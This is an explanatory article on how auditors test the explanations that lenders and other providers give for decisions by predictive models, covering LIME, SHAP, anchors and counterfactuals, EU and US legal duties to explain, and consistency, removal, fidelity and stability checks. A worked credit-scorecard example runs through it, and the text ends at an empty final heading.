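# Explanation-based audits of high-stakes predictive models and their reliance on consistency checks

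## What an audit of explanations is

A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. Lenders use these models to decide on loans, employers to screen job applicants, hospitals to pick out patients at risk, and public agencies to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Many models are too complicated for anyone to see why they produced a particular estimate. The organisation that runs the model (the provider) therefore often sends an explanation with the decision, giving a few reasons or stating what would have changed the outcome.

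An audit is a systematic evaluation of a high-stakes predictive model against some claim, expectation or standard. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, describes audits as a source of information that others, such as regulators and citizen groups, must still use. Explanations give an auditor more information, but each one is also another claim by the provider that needs testing. An auditor who cannot see inside the model tests these claims largely through consistency checks, which compare the explanations with the decisions, with one another, and with the output when the same case is submitted again.

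### A rejected loan application

Suppose a lender's model uses 20 features, or inputs, such as income, existing debts, years in the current job and postcode. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual number higher, at dozens or hundreds, though some of its tests use the German Credit dataset, which also has 20. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £15,000 asks for a loan. The lender turns her down and gives two reasons, that her income is too low and her debts are too high.

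A real model might consist of a thousand decision trees, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with a scorecard that adds up points. Suppose the scorecard adds 3 points for every £1,000 of income, subtracts 4 for every £1,000 of debt, adds 2 for every year in the current job, and treats the other 17 features in the same way. The lender approves anyone with 600 points or more. The average applicant has 620, and this applicant has 570.

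### How providers produce explanations

Four methods are common in work on auditing. All of them give local explanations, which describe the model's behaviour at and around one case. They can all work by feeding altered cases to the model and recording its outputs.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, runs each through the model, and gives less weight to copies that are further from the original. It then fits a linear formula to the weighted answers, using at most a preset number of features, and the formula's coefficients are the explanation. In 2016 a laptop could do this in under three seconds for a model of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies. On the scorecard, a version of LIME that varied the raw amounts would recover the 3 points for income and the minus 4 for debt. For a model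 of 1,000 trees, the formula holds only for files close to the applicant's, and the output doesn't specify how close they must be.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They took from game theory a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together, the Shapley value. Here the players are the features and the payout is the gap between this applicant's score and the average score. With n features, the attribution of feature i is

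φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in a reference dataset, the cases against which the method compares her. In words: reveal her features one at a time, note how far the average output moves when feature i arrives, and average that movement over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee showed that only this rule, among those that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, meets three conditions at once. The numbers must sum to the model's actual output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. With 20 features there are 524,288 sets S for each feature, so in practice software often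 estimates the sum from a sample.

For a linear model with independent features the formula collapses. A feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average:

| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Reference average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 per £1,000 | £30,000 | £40,000 | −30 |
| Debts | −4 per £1,000 | £15,000 | £10,000 | −20 |
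| Years in current job | 2 per year | 6 | 4 | +4 |
| Other 17 features together | | | | −4 |
| Total | | | | −50 |

Subtracting 50 from the average score of 620 gives her score of 570. An attribution is different from a weight. Under the same model, someone earning exactly £40,000 would get an attribution of zero for income, although income matters just as much to that person's score. A different reference dataset would also change every number in the last column.

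With anchors, the provider gives a rule instead of numbers. The search described in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) starts from an empty rule that covers everybody. It tries facts about the applicant as conditions, samples cases that satisfy each candidate rule, runs the model on them, and keeps the condition under which the decision varies least. It stops once the samples give enough statistical confidence that at least 95% of the cases under the rule (the level used in the paper) get the same decision as the applicant. For her, the rule might be "income below £32,000 and debts above £14,000: rejected". A rule's coverage is the share of cases it applies to, and wider coverage is better as long as the rule stays precise. On data from the loan website Lending Club, one anchor had a single condition, a FICO credit score of 649 or less, under which the model predicted a bad loan.

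A counterfactual explanation describes the case closest to the original that would have received a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on £30,000 a year and would have got it on £45,000. An optimiser searches for this closest case, so the result depends on how closeness is measured. They suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the population, then adding up the results. This tends to give answers that alter only one or two features. The applicant on the scorecard is 30 points short, which she could make up with £10,000 more income or £7,500 less debt. If incomes typically vary by £8,000 and debts by £5,000, the income change counts as 1.25 and the debt change as 1.5, so the lender tells her about income.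 The search also needs constraints. In their 2017 test on law-school data, an unconstrained search returned a value of −0.3 for race, which the dataset coded as either 0 or 1.

These outputs commit the provider to different claims. With an anchor, the provider claims that nearly everyone who fits the rule gets the same result, which an auditor can check by looking at other people's results. With a counterfactual, the provider claims that one altered file would get a different result. SHAP values must add up to the score, but they come with no stated region in which they should hold, so *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) leaves them out of its theory of how to audit explanations.

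### Three questions about one rejection

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask whether the explanations match the model. They treat an explanation as a region around the case plus a simple rule that imitates the model inside it. The auditor then estimates the share of the population for whom the rule and the model disagree too often. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a provider could offer explanations that match the model closely and still mislead in some more targeted way.

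Auditing with explanations is a different exercise, in which the auditor uses explanations to find out whether the model has some bad property. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes a protocol in which the auditor submits a case, the provider returns a decision and an explanation, and the auditor either submits another case or stops and answers yes or no. The property it studies is feature sensitivity, the share of case pairs differing only in one feature that receive different decisions. An auditor who suspects that the lender's model uses postcode as a stand-in for race would look for two files that differ only in postcode and receive different decisions. The method works only for properties that depend entirely on the model's decisions, so two models that agree on every possible case must count as equally good or bad. It cannot establish whether the lender meant to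 disadvantage a district, however many cases the auditor submits.

The main analysis in *XAudit* assumes that the provider answers truthfully. An auditor who uses explanations to find bias therefore relies on this assumption, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg want to test.

The applicant probably cares more about whether the lender was right to refuse her. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two senses of "right". A decision is normatively correct if it fits the fact the lender cares about, here whether she would have repaid. Since nobody can observe that in advance, the lender sets a threshold for acceptable risk. A decision is epistemically correct if her true probability of repayment, given her features, falls on the side of the threshold that matches the decision. In practice, the lender uses an estimated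 probability and the data it has on file, and either can be wrong. Suppose she owes £5,000 but a clerk typed £15,000. With the correct figure, she would have 610 points and get the loan. Refusing her is therefore a mistake, even though the lender's stated reason, high debts, matches the model perfectly and the model may be unbiased.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, make a similar distinction and add that the burden of proof differs. Developers and decision-makers must show that the model is fit for use on the whole population, while someone who contests a single past decision must find the error herself. They also distinguish recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. For example, telling a loan applicant to earn £10,000 more is recourse, but it doesn't help her if she thinks the lender misjudged her.

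### Cooperative and adversarial settings

How far an auditor can trust an explanation depends on what its provider stands to gain. Bordt and colleagues call a setting cooperative when everyone involved wants the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model or a company builds a skin-cancer detection tool with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting, the provider gains if the explanation hides something. The standard example is a refused loan, where the bank produces the explanation knowing that the customer may use it to argue that the bank discriminated.

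Whether a setting is adversarial depends on the parties' interests, not on how they behave. An honest bank is still in an adversarial setting with a customer it has refused, because she can't tell it from a dishonest one. Bordt and colleagues observe that many technical papers on explanation methods assume cooperation without saying so, while lawyers debating whether providers have a duty to explain mostly have conflicts in mind. A method that is very good for debugging can still provide weak evidence in a dispute.

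### Access, and who the auditors are

An auditor may have one of three kinds of access:

- Collected decisions: real cases with the decisions and explanations people received, which the auditor did not get to choose.
- Query access: the ability to submit any case, real or invented, and see the answer, without seeing the model's parameters, code or training data.
- Full access: the parameters, code and training data as well.

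Query access is often called "black-box" access. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least this much access, though they agree that queries alone are not enough in some contexts. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argue that serious audits need more. Another weakness of query access is that the provider computes every answer, so the auditor has to assume that the answers come from the model that customers face.

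Auditors can be limited by the number of queries and their computing power as well as by their depth of access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits of small classifiers and varied all three. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating the gap in average predictions between two groups. Access was decisive for catching a provider who passed off the model's response to one case as its response to another.

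The provider's own validators are the people closest to a model. Diakopoulos doubts that a product team's check on its own product should be called an audit, and prefers "evaluation" or "assurance". Hired firms are more independent, but their contract sets the scope of their work. Cen and Alur use "third parties" for regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom the provider neither chooses nor pays. Auditors' access to the model varies widely. *Addressing the regulatory gap*, a 2024 paper on the European audit system, lists a cooperative audit of hiring software from the company pymetrics, in which the auditors saw part of the inner workings, and an audit of Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, in which the auditors could control the model's parameters.

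Journalists usually have less access to the model. They can instead train a mimic, their own model that copies the hidden model's decisions, and explain that. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) revisits an audit of Amazon's product recommendations by the news outlet The Markup and shows that this is risky, because SHAP ranked the features differently depending on which mimic it explained.

Affected people can also act as auditors by pooling what they have received, perhaps with a non-profit to coordinate them. A few hundred refused applicants who compare letters from the lender have only the decisions they collected. They can check whether two people with nearly the same file got the same answer, if the group includes such a pair, but they cannot test what the model would have done with an income of £30,000 and half the debt.

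## Why laws and supervisors ask for explanations

Many lenders put their reasons for refusing an applicant in writing because the law requires it. Without written reasons, refused applicants could not compare their letters. Legislators created these duties so that applicants could argue with the decision. Auditors use the same explanations, but legislators rarely had auditors in mind.

In the EU, the main rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may still make them if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the outcome and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) also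 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR doesn't define that phrase, but two court cases have since clarified who must provide the information and what it must contain.

### Who owes the explanation

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment commitments, and banks use the result. According to *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a commentary on a dispute over SCHUFA, a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan. SCHUFA could therefore argue that it had decided nothing, and the bank could argue that a human had decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it.

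This puts the duty on the organisation that can meet it, since a bank that buys its scores may have only the score. It also means the provider can be two organisations, an agency that runs the model and a lender that issues the decision. An explanation from one may not cover what the other did.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment from the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain its logic. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from adding to what it had already told CK. It had given her her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October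 2019 a federal court found this information inadequate. The company supplied nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, declined to act because it thought the company had done enough.

CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna. The court noticed that the information CK had received showed her to have very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court did a consistency check when it compared the explanation with the decision, and it needed only CK's own papers and the fact that she had been refused.

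The court appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The applicant on the scorecard would get her file, the weights, and her points for each feature: 90 for income, minus 60 for debts, 12 for her years in the job, and so on. She could check whether the points add up to 570. But a dishonest lender could invent a formula afterwards that also gives 570, because there are endless ways to reach one total by adjusting 20 weights. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could verify the rest. An invented formula would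 then have to match all of those scores as well.

The Vienna court believed that no one could check the information for consistency and accuracy without at least the expert's minimum. It reasoned that without such a check, any company could give out incorrect information and the right would be useless. It asked the CJEU whether information counts as "meaningful" only if the recipient can work out whether it is accurate.

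### What the court required

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that people have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in a form the person can understand, however complex the model is. Sending only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard. For a credit profile, the judges thought it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so the lender in the example could probably comply by telling the applicant that £10,000 more income would have got her the loan.

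The expert had wanted the formula because CK could test it. The CJEU did not forbid disclosing formulas, but it considered them, probably rightly, a poor way to explain anything to a layperson. However, the ruling guarantees only a short text in plain language, which gives an auditor much less to test than a formula would.

The CJEU said less about verification. Its joint answer to the Vienna court's question and two others does not require that the recipient be able to test the explanation. When the judges discussed accuracy, they meant the accuracy of the personal data. Under another part of Article 15, CK can check that the company has her address and date of birth right. The Court's adviser, Richard de la Tour (2024), had framed the issue more broadly. His *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* lists both the accuracy of the information and "its consistency with the rating decision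 at issue" among the topics, while the judgment's list mentions only accuracy.

CK did gain the right to have the company explain any difference between the assessment behind the refusal and the one she was shown. The word "actually" also means that a company fails to comply if it describes a procedure it did not use. But CK can't easily detect this from a summary that the company wrote.

### The route for trade secrets

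Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR because EU law requires the competing interests to be weighed case by case, and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must now give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

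This procedure lets an outsider see material that the company would rather keep private, which is more than most third-party auditors see. The material can still be kept confidential, because staff of data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy. The Vienna court also pointed to the EU's trade secrets directive, which allows judges to restrict documents and hearings to a small group that must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers.

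The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court could use the confidential material to check independently that the company's explanation was accurate. The CJEU instead answered that the authority or court receives the material to weigh the competing interests and decide how much access to give. A judge who has the formula could presumably run CK's data through it, and Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand any information they need for their work. But the ruling does not oblige anyone to make this check. It also applies only when a company claims secrecy, so a company with something to hide might do better to send a vague explanation and make no such claim.

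### Consumer loans from November 2026

Borrowers have a separate right under the European Union's new consumer credit directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023). National laws based on it apply from 20 November 2026. In Germany, these laws also cover small loans and "buy now, pay later" deals, according to *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*, a guide from the consumer advice organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW.

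Article 18(8) has a lower threshold than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each score. The borrower can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Under Article 18(9), a lender that rejects her application must tell her, even if she does not ask, that it used automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment, and how to contest the result.

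The directive requires lenders to use accurate information about a borrower's income and expenses, and to check it against independent documents where necessary. The clerk's entry of £15,000 of debt instead of £5,000 would be a problem under this provision. The explanation must be "clear and comprehensible", but Article 18 does not require a check that it describes the model correctly.

Lenders must also document their assessment procedures and keep the information they used. An auditor may find these records more useful than the explanation, because a lender can tailor an explanation to a complaint more easily than it can tailor records that existed before the complaint.

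How much the explanation must contain depends partly on national law. Muller's slides on the German draft law describe its duty to explain credit decisions as "unspecified". Some countries were also late in adapting their credit rules. In early October 2026, Brussels gave Spain two months to do so, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026).

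### Whether Article 86 of the AI Act already applies

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a third right to an explanation. A person can ask for one when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers nearly all the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment. It applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, so it should matter most where a human makes the decision with help from a model and the GDPR's rule on automated decisions does not apply.

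In July 2026 an amendment postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but not Article 86. It postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe reads the amendment the same way in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), which says that duties the amendment does not specifically address keep their dates.

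Even so, the right may have little effect before December 2027, although the new timetable leaves this unclear. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules in Section 1 of Chapter III apply. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which lists credit scoring regardless of when those rules apply.

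The exemption for older systems is a more lasting problem. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly after it. Read literally, this means a private lender that introduced its scorecard in 2025 and never significantly changes the design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

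The Act also lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, obtain the documentation that companies keep under the Act if they need it for their work. Since the amendment, they must request it from the national market surveillance authority, which obtains it from the company where necessary. An equality body could compare these documents with the explanations that people have received, though the documents, like the explanations, are the company's own account of its system.

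### Specific reasons in American credit law

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires them to state the specific principal reasons. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

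The commentary also suggests how a lender that uses a scoring system can pick the reasons. One acceptable method is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. On the scorecard, the applicant scored 30 points below average on income and 20 below on debts, so the lender would name those two. For a simple scorecard, this amounts to ranking the SHAP values. Under the commentary, the lender may instead compare her with applicants who only just passed. If they had lower incomes than the average applicant, debts might come first. Both orders would be lawful, so finding them in different letters would not show an auditor that the lender had lied.

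In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that a lender may not use a model so complicated that the lender cannot state the specific reasons for a refusal. A footnote added that lenders who rely on after-the-fact explanation methods must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation. This comes closer than the European texts to requiring evidence that an explanation is true. Yet the bureau set no test or error rate, and it left the validation to the lender. The circular is also only guidance, which the bureau can withdraw, whereas the duty to give specific reasons is in the statute and Regulation B.

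### What bank supervisors ask validators to check

Banks employ validators to test their models before and during use. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set out the classic version of the job in their 2011 guidance on model risk. Validators were to check whether a model's design was sound, monitor it in operation and compare its forecasts with actual outcomes. These tasks all concern the model itself, and the guidance contained no procedure for testing an explanation sent to a customer. The explanation methods LIME and SHAP did not yet exist.

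Canada's banking supervisor published a new version of its model-risk guideline, E-23, in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. It covers AI models and calls for closer scrutiny of riskier ones. In the same month, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues published *Managing explanations* through the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They warned that available explanation techniques have notable limitations, and suggested that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the risks properly. On this view, an explanation is one control among several, and a bank with strong testing and monitoring could rely on weaker explanations. That makes sense for a supervisor worried about a bank's losses, but it is less useful to a refused applicant, who has no access to the bank's testing.

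### Whether the duties are too weak

Critics think the European duties produce paperwork. A legal scholar in Poland calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post about the CK ruling. The European consumer organisation BEUC is more hopeful, but warns in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without official guidelines Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation".

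BEUC wants companies to send explanations without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request. It wants consumers to get the explanation first and then, if it suggests a breach of the Act, complain to the market surveillance authority. BEUC expects explanations to help people spot problems such as biased data, poor validation or missing human oversight.

An explanation may not reveal bias, because the company under suspicion writes it. A lender that trained its model on biased data has an incentive to leave this out, and many lenders will not know that their data is biased. If people complain only when an explanation reveals a problem, a misleading explanation also prevents complaints. The authority would be better placed to find misleading explanations if it checked a sample itself, including those that nobody had complained about.

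There is still a good case for keeping the duties. The CJEU mainly argues that people cannot effectively contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, and even a false explanation gives them something definite to dispute. CK's explanation, for example, was poor and apparently wrong, but it committed the company to a score and a method, and a court could see that these did not match the refusal. If the company had been free to say nothing, the court could not have made that comparison. BEUC adds that a duty to explain may lead companies to avoid criteria they would be embarrassed to disclose.

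## The consistency checks auditors run

The Vienna court compared one explanation with one decision. Researchers have since developed several checks of this kind that an auditor can run over many cases. Most produce a score, so the auditor also has to choose a pass mark, and few checks have an obvious one. One check requires access only to decision letters, while another requires the model's parameters.

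### Same explanation, same decision

If two applicants get identical explanations and opposite decisions, the explanation has left out something that mattered. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turned this idea into a score. Write f(x) for the decision on case x and e(x) for its explanation. The consistency at x is

m(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x) )

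where x′ is another case drawn at random from the population. In words, this is the share of people with the same explanation who also got the same decision. The average over all cases is the score for the whole system, and 1 is perfect.

To estimate consistency from a sample, the auditor takes each case in turn, finds the other cases with the same explanation, and calculates what share of them got the same decision. A case with a unique explanation counts as zero. The estimate is the average of these values across all cases.

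Auditors need only collected decisions for this check, but the decisions must include some approvals. If every applicant in the group was refused, the lender would get a perfect score because everyone got the same decision.

Dasgupta and colleagues add a second measure, sufficiency, which compares the model's prediction for a case with its predictions for everyone the explanation applies to, even if those people received different explanations. Sufficiency suits anchors but can't be used on SHAP values, which don't specify which people they apply to. In a 2022 test on census data, one anchor applied to 7,438 people, and the model made the same prediction for 7,049 of them, a sufficiency of 0.95. A narrower anchor for the same person applied to 1,690 people and had a sufficiency of 0.98.

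SHAP cannot fail the consistency check if its values are exact, because identical values add up to identical scores. However, exact values almost never repeat, and on the census data SHAP's estimated consistency was 0.02. Rounding the values to one decimal place raised it to 0.95, and keeping only the plus and minus signs gave 0.68. Auditors should therefore report the rounding rule with the score. A theorem also shows that if every explanation is unique, there are cases where no finite sample can distinguish a perfectly consistent explainer from one whose true consistency is 0.5.

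A low consistency score can mean that the explanations omit something, that the auditor's rounding grouped different explanations together, or that too few explanations repeat. If two people received exactly the same explanation but different decisions, the explanations must omit something. A high score doesn't show that the stated reason had anything to do with the decision. For example, a lender could pass by giving every refused applicant one stock phrase and every approved applicant another.

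### Removing the features ranked highest

An auditor who can query the model can test the reason an explanation gives. The auditor usually replaces the feature that the explanation ranks highest with a neutral value, such as its average in the reference dataset, and resubmits the case. If the feature mattered, the output should change.

Suppose five more applicants come to the lender with the scorecard, and for each of them the other 17 features add up to 532 points. The lender explains every decision by time in the current job, where the average is 4 years.

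| Applicant | Income | Debts | Years in job | Score | Decision | Reason given | Score with 4 years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £28,000 | £12,000 | 2 | 572 | Refused | Short time in job | 576 |
| B | £32,000 | £12,000 | 1 | 582 | Refused | Short time in job | 588 |
| C | £30,000 | £10,000 | 3 | 588 | Refused | Short time in job | 590 |
| D | £44,000 | £8,000 | 7 | 646 | Approved | Long time in job | 640 |
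| E | £40,000 | £9,000 | 9 | 634 | Approved | Long time in job | 624 |

The lender passes the consistency check. A, B and C share a reason and a refusal, D and E share a reason and an approval, so all five cases count as 1 and the average is 1. (Had the lender approved C and still cited a short time in the job, A and B would count as 0.5 and C as 0, for an average of 0.6.)

It fails the removal check because setting everyone's time in the job to 4 years moves no score by more than 10 points and changes no decision. Setting income to the average of £40,000 instead would raise A, B and C to 608, 606 and 618, and all three would get the loan.

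An explanation can fail a consistency check even when the factor it names was enough to cause the decision. Suppose another model refuses anyone who earns less than £32,000 or owes more than £14,000. The original applicant, who earns £30,000 and owes £15,000, meets both conditions. If the lender names low income as the reason and the auditor replaces her income with the average, the model still refuses her because of her debts, so the explanation fails. If the auditor instead keeps her income and replaces everything else, the explanation passes, because her income alone leads to a refusal.

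The first of these measures, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the model's support for its decision when the auditor removes the named features. Sufficiency is the drop when the auditor keeps only those features, and it differs from what Dasgupta and colleagues call sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order, so the choice of measure may determine which explanation ranks higher.

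Replacing features one at a time can also create profiles of people who don't exist, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years of credit history. The auditor learns little about real applicants from the model's output for such a profile. One remedy is to remove the feature from the training data and retrain, but then the auditor is testing a different model from the one the lender uses.

A dishonest provider can exploit the artificial cases that LIME or SHAP generates. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) used models that decided on a protected feature alone, for example favouring men in the German Credit data, but behaved differently on those artificial cases. They tested whether explanations naming the real feature scored higher than explanations naming a decoy on two removal-type measures. The first, how far the output moves when the top feature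 changes, got 3 of 10 comparisons wrong. The second, how little the output moves when unimportant features change, got 7 of 10 wrong. On one German Credit model, the decoy scored 0.148 on the first measure and the real feature scored 0.032.

The proposed alternative uses only real cases. It finds the people closest to the applicant on just the feature named in the explanation, then checks whether the model gave them the same decision. This identified the honest explanations in all ten comparisons. But it rewards any feature that predicts the decision, so I expect a close proxy for the real reason would also score well.

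### Local fidelity

Removal shows whether the output moves. An auditor can also ask whether it moves by as much as the explanation implies. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the infidelity of an explanation φ as

INFD = E[ ( I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here f is the model's numerical output, and I is a random change that the auditor subtracts from the file. The product I·φ is the drop in output that the explanation predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the drop that actually occurs. The auditor squares the difference between the two drops and averages it over many changes, so a perfect score is zero.

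On the scorecard, a correct explanation gives income a weight of 3 points per £1,000 and debts a weight of −4. If an applicant's income falls by £2,000 and her debts fall by £1,000, the explanation predicts a drop of 6 − 4 = 2 points, which matches the actual change in her score. If the lender had claimed that income is worth only 1 point per £1,000, the prediction would be a rise of 2 points, an error of 4, or 16 after squaring. Auditors must first convert SHAP values to weights, because they are contributions. The applicant's income is £10,000 below average and contributes −30 points, so dividing the contribution by the shortfall gives 3 points per £1,000.

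The result depends on which changes the auditor tries. Yeh and colleagues showed that for one mix of changes, the explanation with the lowest infidelity corresponds to the Shapley values. For very small changes, it is the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. Rawal and colleagues conclude that an auditor who tests with the same kind of artificial changes as LIME uses will mostly favor LIME.

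Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's version avoids some of these problems by using real people instead of invented changes, although it can require a lot of data. In either version, if the provider claimed that the explanation would hold for the cases tested, a large error proves that it misdescribes the model there. A small error gives no information about cases the auditor did not test.

### Stability when the case changes slightly

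Two applicants who differ by £50 of income should usually get much the same explanation. To check this, the auditor requests explanations for many files close to the original and records the largest difference. Yeh and colleagues call this max-sensitivity:

SENS = max ‖ φ(y) − φ(x) ‖ over all y with ‖ y − x ‖ ≤ r

The radius r sets what counts as close, and a lower result means a more stable explanation.

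The easiest way to get a perfect result is to send everybody the same explanation. If the lender tells every applicant that income adds 1 point per £1,000 and debt subtracts 1, the largest difference is zero for any applicant and any radius. These explanations contain no information about the model, since the lender could have written them before building it.

A constant explanation can be accurate. The scorecard's real weights are also the same for everyone, so an explanation that reports them has a max-sensitivity of zero too. The true weights and the invented ones therefore both score perfectly on the stability check, and the infidelity check is needed to distinguish them.

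Instability also does not prove that an explanation is wrong. If a model refuses everyone earning below £32,000, applicants earning £31,900 and £32,100 ought to get different explanations. Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* addresses this by testing whether the explanation changes when the prediction does. For each of 1,000 test images, the method hides random parts 5,000 times. It then ranks the parts by their effect on the prediction and by their effect on the explanation, and correlates the two rankings. A constant explanation gets no credit on this test because it never changes.

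Providers can also make explanations more stable by averaging them over nearby cases. This can be legitimate, since Yeh and colleagues found that moderate averaging often lowered infidelity too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed, and that the conflict is between fidelity at the case itself and fidelity averaged over the cases around it. A refused applicant probably wants an explanation that is faithful to their own case.

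Scores also vary with the type of model. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), LIME explanations on German Credit had a stability score of 0.791 for a random forest and 0.636 for LightGBM, another tree-based model. Higher scores mean more stable explanations. A supervisor who set one pass mark for every lender would therefore influence which types of model lenders use.

### Stability across repeated runs

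In this check, the auditor generates the explanation again for the same, unchanged case. LIME draws its altered copies of the case at random, so the second explanation can differ from the first. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with a random forest of 500 trees as the model. Only three features appeared consistently in the explanations.

A common score is the overlap between the top features in two runs, known as the Jaccard index:

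J = | A ∩ B | / | A ∪ B |

If one run names income, debts and postcode, and the next names income, debts and age, the runs share two of the four features named across both, so the Jaccard index J is 0.5. The problem has persisted since 2021. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) reports J values as low as 0.15 for standard LIME on models that detect network attacks.

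Feature overlap ignores the size of the coefficients. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), which uses credit-risk data, therefore has one index for whether repeated explanations select the same features and another for whether their coefficients are similar, both from 0 to 100. On credit data from the scoring company FICO, *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) reports a coefficient index of 63 to 65 for the official LIME software and 72 for the toolkit's own version. It reports no noticeable difference in whether the same features came back, so the coefficient index can differ without a noticeable difference in the feature index.

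An explanation that fails this check depends partly on chance. If a lender's letter would have named different reasons on another run, the applicant can fairly object to relying on it. Passing proves very little, because the provider can fix the random seed to get the same output every time, and methods without randomness score 1 automatically. El-Mahmoud and colleagues report a perfect score for LIME on a neural network trained on one of their datasets. It named the same top features in every run, but the correlation between a feature's importance and the effect of replacing it was only 0.19.

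### Agreement between methods

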